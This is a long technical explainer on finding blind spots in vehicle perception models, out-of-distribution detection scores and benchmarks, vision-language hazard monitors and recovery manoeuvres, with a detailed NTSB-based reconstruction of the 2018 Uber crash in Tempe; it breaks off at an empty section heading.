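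The team tested GH-ESD on about 12,000 pictures, including 3,769 street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. Three researchers had defined the error slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. For object detection, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Precision at 10 is the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked members that belong to it. GH-ESD also proposed far fewer slices, 102 compared with 3,666, and a larger share of them were relevant. This matters because precision at 10 doesn't penalise a method for false slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a version of the measure to compare a newer method with Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and HiBug2. In that version, only the best match for each true slice counts, so adding more slices can never lower the score.

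Proposals based only on the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62, while those drawn from the pictures scored 0.21. The benchmark therefore mostly rewarded difficulties a well-informed person might have guessed, which is unsurprising because experts had defined the slices. The benchmark's creators had also removed all errors outside those slices, so a real test set would be harder.

The discovered slices did help with a repair. The team retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by people, and its bicycle score rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100. Ordinary retraining on all the bicycle pictures raised it only to 28.6. The two runs also used different training methods, so part of the gain may not be due to the slice.

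### Cases missing from the test set

Like Lakkaraju and colleagues' search, slice discovery can't find weaknesses on cases missing from the test data. If no test picture shows a wheelchair user, no slice will contain one, however badly the model would do on such pictures. A language model might still suggest wheelchair users as a weakness, but there would be no pictures to check this with. The Apple team had a milder form of this problem, with too few pictures to decide whether cars heavily hidden by trees cause errors.

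Spotlight may also miss a blind spot that has only a few examples in the test set. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, its 2% minimum means a group must have a total weight of at least 200. If 50 of the pictures show wheelchair users, at least three-quarters of the weight must come from other pictures. Even if the model gets all 50 wrong, its correct answers on the others could hide the problem. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, since a model may still fail on important slices that the tool missed.

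Generating new pictures is one way around the limit. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to produce road scenes meant to make an object detector fail. The detector made errors on 6.58% of them, such as missing the car, misclassifying it or reporting objects that weren't there. This figure is hard to interpret without the detector's error rate on comparable photographs. The sample also seems to have been small, because the paper compares 76 generated pictures with the original car image, and five failures in 76 would give 6.58%.

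Some of the generated scenes had uneven road markings or unnatural text. Gannamaneni and colleagues caution that generated images can bias a test because they differ from real ones, so a failure might reflect a flaw in the image rather than the model. To check, a developer would need to find or stage the same situation and record it with a real camera.

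## Detecting unfamiliar input while a system runs

No test set contains every situation a vehicle will meet, so many researchers want the software to detect unfamiliar input while it drives, which they call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A typical detector computes a score for how unfamiliar an input looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold on familiar data because they have no examples of the unfamiliar inputs to come. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) score each recording of normal operation against all the others, then choose the threshold so that a set share of the recordings, such as 95%, stay below it. The other 5% indicate how often normal operation would set off a false alarm.

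Such a detector can't catch every confident error, because some inputs that a model gets wrong, like the white dog, look familiar.

### Four common scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the model's own confidence. Inputs with a low score are treated as unfamiliar. This score misses unfamiliar inputs when the model is confident about them, but it remains hard to beat on many benchmarks, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

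The energy score keeps information that softmax discards. Its usual form is

E(x) = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where zₖ is again the model's score for class k. Energy is high when every class has a low score. The roadside shape with scores of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of −4.1. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same softmax probabilities but an energy of 5.9, so a detector could flag the shape as resembling none of the classes. However, class scores can also grow with distance from the training data. In the earlier two-class example, making the input ten times larger changes the energy from −1.3 to −10, and the detector would rate the stranger input as more familiar.

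Two other scores use the model's features instead of its class scores. The Mahalanobis distance is

M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the list of features for x, μ_c is the average list for class c in the training data, and Σ measures how much the features normally vary around those averages. An input counts as unfamiliar when it is far from every class average relative to this variation. Suppose two unrelated features typically vary by 1 and 10 within a class. A difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to the total for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

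Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that each class forms a single oval cloud. It is

N(x) = ‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖

where f₍ₖ₎ is the feature list of the k-th closest training example. With k = 10, an input counts as unfamiliar if it has fewer than ten training examples nearby. Sinha and colleagues use only the single most similar earlier observation. That makes the check simple, but one odd recording in the collection is then enough to make similar oddities look familiar.

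### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for the X-ray models above. Here it measures how well a method tells unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, without depending on any one threshold. It is given as a percentage, and guessing scores 50%.

A vehicle has to use some threshold, so researchers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, usually abbreviated FPR95. They set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and measure the share of familiar ones that it flags by mistake. Some papers reverse the roles. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) sets the threshold to let 95% of familiar inputs through and defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through. Under that definition, an FPR95 of 40% means that the detector misses 40% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5%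 of familiar ones.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose one camera frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of these frames and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over 10 million frames, it would produce these alarms:

| Type of frame | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

That is about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. At ten frames per second, the vehicle would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For true alarms to be as common as false ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

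Tracking objects across frames can remove many of these false alarms, because a real object stays in view. Suppose each unfamiliar object is visible for 30 frames and the vehicle meets one every 3 million frames. Between encounters, the detector wrongly flags about 30,000 frames. If an alarm requires three flagged frames in a row, and the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame, about three false alarms remain per encounter. In practice the errors are not independent, since an odd shadow can cause an error in every frame that shows it. If a tenth of the 30,000 flagged frames came from lasting causes like this, each in view for 30 frames, about 100 false alarms would remain.

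In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of filter. Their monitor examines a new window of video every two seconds, so requiring three detections in a row would add four seconds of delay.

A severity filter checks whether the unfamiliar thing matters. A plastic bag and a mattress may be equally unusual, but only the mattress is worth braking for. Sinha and colleagues use a language model to judge, for each alarm, whether the vehicle needs to react. If such a check dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the frame-by-frame example and 10% of the true ones, about 12 false alarms would remain for each true one. However, a severity filter can also make a confident error and dismiss a real hazard.

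A vehicle can also ignore anything off the road. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes its gains on small road hazards to its spatial filter. Its FPR95 on these hazards was 2.43 percentage points lower than that of a similar method.

### Results on photographs

Most comparisons of detectors use OpenOOD, a public test platform. The original paper, *OpenOOD* (2022), distinguishes near-OOD pictures, which show new kinds of object in a familiar style, from far-OOD pictures, which also have an obviously different style. The second version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. The AUROC figures below are for one ImageNet classifier and come from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026).

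| Unfamiliar pictures | Type | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| NINCO | Near | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| Textures | Far | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 94.0% | 97.4% |

Another method, ReAct, shows a similar gap. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that ReAct with a 50-layer network had AUROCs of 73% to 82% on the near sets and 92% to 96% on the far ones.

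*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) offers a clue to the cause. Its detector records the normal range of each feature in groups of similar training pictures, then counts how many of a new picture's features fall outside those ranges. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding features from earlier layers, which respond to edges and colours, raised AUROC on far pictures from 83.5% to 90.0%. It lowered AUROC on near pictures from 79.6% to 77.1%, because their edges and colours resemble those of the training pictures. An unfamiliar kind of road user on an ordinary street is much closer to the near case.

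The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of score. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that for one network, the energy score averaged an AUROC of 52.6% on far out-of-distribution pictures, barely better than guessing, while maximum softmax probability reached 82.3%. A developer therefore can't assume that a score that ranks well in published tests will work on a different model.

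Some benchmarks also wrongly label pictures as unfamiliar when they contain an object that the model knows, and then count it as an error if a detector accepts them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares full test sets with small samples from which people removed such pictures. For a large modern network, the lowest FPR95 on the SSB easy set was 30.0% with all the pictures and 7.3% with the cleaned sample.

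Near cases remain hard even after the data is cleaned. The same paper introduces 655 unfamiliar pictures found within ImageNet's validation set. The best AUROC from 21 detectors was 84.2% on these, compared with 92.7% on SSB-hard. The best FPR95 was 65.0%, which means that the detector would either miss 65% of unfamiliar inputs or flag 65% of familiar ones, depending on the definition used.

### Results on road scenes

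Road-scene benchmarks test how well a detector marks the unfamiliar pixels in a picture, a task called anomaly segmentation. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, describes the main ones. In Fishyscapes, the Static part contains artificially inserted objects and the Lost & Found part contains real ones. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses photographs of real anomalous objects. In its general street scenes, an anomaly is anything outside 19 standard classes such as cars and pedestrians. A newer dataset, Spotting the Unexpected, extends the task to 3D.

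These benchmarks report FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalous ones. They also report average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over different detection rates. *OoDDINO* (2025) gives these results for Fishyscapes.

| Method | Static, AP | Static, FPR95 | Lost & Found, AP | Lost & Found, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
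| Maximum softmax probability | 26.8% | 23.3% | 40.3% | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.4% | 11.7% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| RPL (2023) | 92.5% | 0.85% | 70.6% | 2.5% |
| OoDDINO | 95.3% | 0.27% | 93.1% | 0.06% |

Detection has improved greatly since the early methods, even allowing for OoDDINO's result being self-reported. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's general anomalies, the road-aware method above reached an average precision of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9%.

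A pixel-level rate, however, is a poor guide to how often a vehicle would react. In an image of two million pixels, 0.06% is 1,200 pixels, which could be scattered specks that a simple filter removes or one false obstacle in the lane. Results look worse on measures that count whole objects. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), a new method scored 70.1 out of 100 on such a measure for road obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan, compared with 69.8 for its predecessor.

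The benchmarks also favour objects that are themselves unfamiliar, rather than familiar objects in the wrong setting. A stop sign printed on a billboard, which researchers call a semantic anomaly, has familiar pixels and a familiar label, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar pixels is unlikely to flag it.

### What familiar data can't teach

In 2022, Fang and colleagues asked whether a program can learn OOD detection at all. It sees only familiar examples, yet its detector must come close to the best available one whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. The theory measures a detector by its total error:

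R = (1 − π) × R_in + π × R_out

Here π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and R_in and R_out are the detector's errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in a simple setting where the two kinds of input never overlap, detection is learnable only if the program can choose from every possible way of dividing the inputs, except perhaps the one that rejects everything.

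The proof supposes that one division of inputs into familiar and unfamiliar is missing, then constructs a case in which that division is correct. The available detectors can reduce R_in, the error on familiar inputs, to zero, but some error on unfamiliar inputs always remains, and the program can't learn how to minimise it from familiar examples. Real networks can represent only some divisions, so the theorem rules out a universal guarantee for them in this setting, but not a detector that works on the unfamiliar things a vehicle will actually meet.

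Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that such negative results are too pessimistic and that detection works reasonably well in practice. The negative results require one fixed number of training examples to be enough for every case considered. If the number can vary by case, several of the results become positive. Detection is then learnable in principle in those settings, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies may not know when there is enough data.

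### Models that rate foreign images as likely

Generative models learn how probable each possible input is, but low probability is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar pictures are simpler than the training ones.

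Even the most probable outcome can be unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. Typical sequences have about 90 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input's likelihood is typical, and treating unusually high values as suspicious too. The test detected the foreign pictures in several of the earlier problem cases.

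Li and colleagues object that "typical" has several definitions, which can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary. They also argue that even a perfect model of familiar data lacks half the information needed. Suppose familiar values cluster around 0 and foreign ones around 2, both with a spread of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar values, −2 and 2 are equally unlikely. But if familiar and foreign values are equally common, 2 is about seven times as likely to be foreign as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as foreign. The familiar data doesn't show which side the foreign values are on.

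### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to the common scores. Softmax and energy scores measure whether a model is uncertain which known label fits, and feature distances measure whether its internal description of the input is unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

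A model can also be uncertain about familiar input. Some familiar ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the correct label ambiguous. In the researchers' tests, scores based on uncertainty distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

They also tested the usual remedies:

- Adding an "anything else" class worked when the new objects resembled its training examples. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
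- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of foreign pictures improved detection on most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered pictures of known objects.
- Bayesian methods got worse at detection as the familiar data grew, since more data left the model less unsure about its own weights. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles share this problem.
- Larger models helped, but slowly. Even for a very large pretrained network, a classifier trained on both familiar and foreign examples could not fully separate them by their features.

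The experiments are strong evidence against using any of these scores as a general test for unfamiliar input, but weaker evidence against using one as a partial warning. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that broad pretraining generally helps. *Don't Replace, Complement* found that adding a second signal to maximum softmax probability raised average AUROC from 78.3% to 82.6% on unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data.

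Moreover, a vehicle needs to check whether its planned action is safe, not where an input came from, so a detector's failure to flag a harmless novelty doesn't matter. Li and colleagues make the related point that many applications should handle mildly altered data well, not merely flag it. But this standard is harder to apply, because somebody has to judge what the scene requires.

### Vision-language models as monitors

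A vision-language model can in principle make that judgement because it has learned about far more than the driving system's own classes. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 such models on photographs from a vehicle's camera. When asked directly whether a scene was anomalous, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 70% of the anomalies and took 24.9 seconds on average, while GPT-5 caught 77% and took 28.7 seconds.

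The team then had a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before judging the whole scene. With an older Gemini model, this raised detection from 62% to 90%, but took five queries and 17.8 seconds. To save time, the team used this kind of procedure to label thousands of pictures, had people correct some of the labels, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the results. That model answered in 0.08 seconds.

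Runwal and colleagues tested a model of similar size on clips made for the British driving theory test. They reduced its processing time from about 25 seconds per frame to about half a second. One further compression method saved another 0.05 seconds but cut detection from 77% to 11%. The same method had worked well on still pictures, so a developer who tested it only on those would have missed the failure.

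*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the vehicle's behaviour instead of the scene alone. The monitor uses part of a clip to predict what the vehicle should do, then compares this prediction with what the vehicle did. For example, a vehicle should drive past a stop sign on a billboard, so braking for it counts as an error.

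| Monitor | Test material | Anomalies caught | Normal cases flagged | Delay | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, trained model | Photographs | 91% | About 3% | 0.08 s | 1 m |
| Runwal and colleagues | Driving-test clips | 77% | 47% | 0.49 s | 7 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated clips | 77% | 12% | 46.9 s | 650 m |

The tests and computers differed between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. The first monitor looks close to usable in a test where half the pictures were anomalous. If only one scene in 100,000 were anomalous, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce more than 3,000 false alarms for each true one. The monitor was also tested on still pictures, so its result doesn't show whether it can detect hazards that only movement reveals.

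Runwal and colleagues aimed for their monitor to catch at least 90% of hazards and for at least 80% of its alarms to be correct. They say that it meets the second target, but they base this on still pictures of road damage. On video, only 38% of its alarms were correct. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

The third monitor requires data on what the vehicle did, and its delay is too long for a timely warning anyway, so it would be better suited to checking recorded drives. The delay figure comes from a variant with hand-marked decision times, which detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Such failures are usually more dangerous than needless reactions.

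Faster designs divide the work into two stages. In Sinha and colleagues' design, a small onboard computer compares a short description of the current scene with descriptions of earlier, normal operation 20 times per second. It sends only unusual scenes to a slower language model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the monitor is meant to prevent.

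### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

Some alarms, such as Tesla's warning about a degraded camera view, concern the sensors, and others concern the scene. In either case, the vehicle can slow down, leave a larger gap, change lanes, pull over, stop where it is or ask for remote assistance. The best choice depends on what caused the alarm, which the vehicle may not have identified yet.

To deal with this, Sinha and colleagues estimate the longest time the language model will need. Until its answer arrives, the planner allows only movements from which the vehicle could still continue normally or carry out any of its recovery plans. A car might slow down enough to pull onto the shoulder if the obstacle proves real, but keep moving in case it is only a shadow. This protects the vehicle only if the answer arrives within the estimated time and a recovery plan is available.

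*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds recovery places before they are needed. Finding one with a vision-language model can take several seconds, so the system searches during normal operation for places that fit a description such as "vacant road shoulders" and stores their positions. After an alarm, a fast planner looks for a route to one of them that avoids obstacles and places with signs of danger. On artificial descriptions of road scenes, the best version of the danger check recognised 83% of unsafe descriptions and accepted 98% of safe ones. The 17% it missed matter because a shoulder with workers or a fire nearby could be more dangerous than the lane the car left.

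*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a simpler approach, which calculates the positions and speeds the vehicle could reach in the next few moments. If any of them is unsafe, a separate safety controller takes over. This doesn't require identifying the unfamiliar object, but it does require knowing which positions are unsafe.

Stopping can create a hazard, even though it seems the natural default. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard while another follows 10 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes one second to react, that car travels 14 metres before it begins to brake, and the two collide even if both brake equally well. A vehicle that stops more gently can still end up in a live lane, on a railway crossing or in the way of a fire engine. Runwal and colleagues' hazard analysis therefore treats a needless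 emergency response as a safety hazard, though less severe than a missed danger.

A car that stopped for a false alarm every ten seconds would be undrivable and would endanger the traffic behind it. The car should therefore respond to early alarms with mild, reversible actions, such as easing off the accelerator, and reserve stronger ones for alarms that persist or that a second check confirms. Even then, it often has to choose a stopping place using the same cameras and object detectors that may have misread the scene, and these can be just as confidently wrong about whether the shoulder is empty.

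## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, traced through the software

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona, pushing a bicycle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in the supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*.

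The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and nothing blocked the view between the car and Herzberg. The speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h), the highest speed Uber allowed for testing there. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to it. The car was within its operational design domain and the ADS reported no faults, so neither usual reason for a fallback applied.

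### From a class to a predicted path

The ADS combined data from lidar, radar and cameras to sort each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the ADS treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but the ADS could still predict a crossing from the person's observed movement if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

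Whenever an object's class changed, the ADS stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as new. Software can't calculate speed or direction from a single position. If a person is 3 metres from the kerb and a second later is 4.5 metres from it, they are moving at 1.5 metres per second and, at that speed, will be 9 metres out after another three seconds. With only the second position, the software can't distinguish this person from someone standing still.

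### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the NTSB's timeline. Radar made the first detection, and lidar supplied all the later classes.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane | None |
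| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found that it could no longer steer around her, and withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph when radar first detected Herzberg. It had already begun to slow slightly for a right turn ahead when the ADS recognised the emergency. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the ADS, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

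### Why the predicted paths were wrong

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the ADS predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the adjacent lane. Each time the ADS reclassified her, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement.

The lost tracking history probably doesn't explain the whole error. The timeline lists only changes, so the ADS appears to have classified her as a bicycle continuously from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second would move more than 1.5 metres sideways. The ADS still predicted that she would stay in the left lane, probably because that was the goal it assigned to bicycles in that lane. The NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on many more factors than its timeline shows.

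IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gave a different explanation, that the ADS could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Some of the NTSB's wording supports this, since both documents link the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. However, the NTSB's final report also states that the ADS could identify pedestrians and describes how it predicted their paths away from crosswalks. The design did not assign pedestrians in those locations the goal of crossing the street.

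### The delay and the missing brakes

The ADS treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the ADS did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

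If the danger remained after that second, the ADS would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe.

The braking limits mattered as well as the delay. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring brake lag, suggests that immediate braking within these limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted later, it would have been about 23 mph.

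The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

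The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results may be too optimistic. But Thatcham Research in the UK also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course, using a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Whether this was a confident error

Neither NTSB document gives probabilities for the classes or the paths, so calling the ADS's behavior a "confident error" is only an interpretation.

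The classification appears unstable, but that doesn't prove the classifier had low confidence. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, examined driving data from Lyft and found that 2.1% of detected objects changed class while under observation, even though the classifier nearly always gave one class a probability close to 100%. Uber's classifier may likewise have given each wrong class a high probability in turn, or it may have had low confidence throughout.

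The class "other" is easier to interpret, because the software was treating Herzberg as a known unknown whenever it assigned her that class. That called for caution, but the software was designed to assume that unknown objects would stay still.

The changes of class could have served as a warning. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes simple checks on a model's output, such as one that triggers when an object changes class rapidly in a video. Because these checks don't rely on the model's confidence, they can catch confident errors. In Tempe, such a check could have triggered at least 2.7 seconds before impact, after several changes. It would also produce false alarms, since at Lyft's rate a scene with 50 objects would contain about one that changes class. A practical version might count only repeated changes by objects near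 the car's path.

Smoothing out the class switches would probably not have been enough. Ivanovic and colleagues tried replacing each class with the most common one over half a second, but this corrected only 1% to 3% of the switches. In Tempe, the replacement would also have been wrong, because all the classes it could have been chosen from were wrong.

"Confident error" better describes the predicted paths, at least in effect, because the planner did not slow the car in case Herzberg kept walking. Overconfidence is a known weakness of path prediction, and *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) reports reducing it by giving the prediction model the uncertainty in an object's measured position and movement. Ivanovic and colleagues improved predictions by giving the model the probability of every class instead of only the most likely class. That would have helped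 in Tempe only if the classifier had given "pedestrian" a meaningful probability and the prediction software had then allowed for a crossing.

The software predicted the wrong paths because its designers assumed it did not need to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. This assumption was not a model output, so it had no confidence score that a monitor could check.

### What more training data would have repaired

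| Fault | Would more training data have repaired it? |
|---|---|
| The ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian | Possibly |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | No, this was a design rule |
| The ADS assumed unknown objects would stay still | No, this was a design rule |
| A change of class discarded the tracking history | No, though steadier classes would have triggered it less often |
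| The ADS delayed and limited emergency braking | Not directly, though fewer false alarms would have weakened the case for the delay |
| The Volvo's emergency braking was off | No |

More examples of people pushing bicycles at night might have led the ADS to classify Herzberg correctly. If it had done so early and consistently, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even under the old rules. Better data could conceivably have prevented this crash, but the protection would have been fragile, because a single change of class would still have erased her movement history.

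Neither NTSB document describes the training data, so any gap in that data is a guess. Kang and colleagues list several causes of systematic errors, including incomplete training data, noisy inputs, and differences between training and real use. Uber later replayed the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But that version contained many changes, including a new way of combining sensor data, so the result can't show whether additional training examples made the difference.

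Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber trained its operators for them with motorised dummies on a closed course. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the final report that more than 70% of US pedestrian deaths occur between intersections. More recordings of such crossings would not have changed the software rule that excluded them.

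*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, cites an analysis of the crash that found Uber was slow to learn from its driving data because there was too much to review. The analysis also found undue pressure to deliver a working system.

### The probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, according to records. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

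The NTSB also linked her inattention to automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the ADS driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Two further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. According to *What's my role?*, prosecutors said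 in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with extensive changes to the software. The ADS now kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

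Uber returned to two operators per car, installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the new software would have behaved at the speeds Uber had used in Tempe.

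## Vehicles that failed to detect or predict what was in front of them

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash step by step because they had Uber's software records. The public record of most other failures is much less detailed. Often it is mainly a software recall, a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that software has a safety defect. The company responsible writes the notice, and the remedy is usually a software update. A recall's size is the number of vehicles that ran the software, not the number that crashed.

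In five recalls filed from 2023 to 2025, three by Waymo and two by the robotaxi company Cruise, the standard form's field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR", for "not reported". Readers can't infer the cause from the update either, because engineers can change a vehicle's behaviour by retraining a model on new examples, rewriting a rule or moving a threshold.

### Chains and gates

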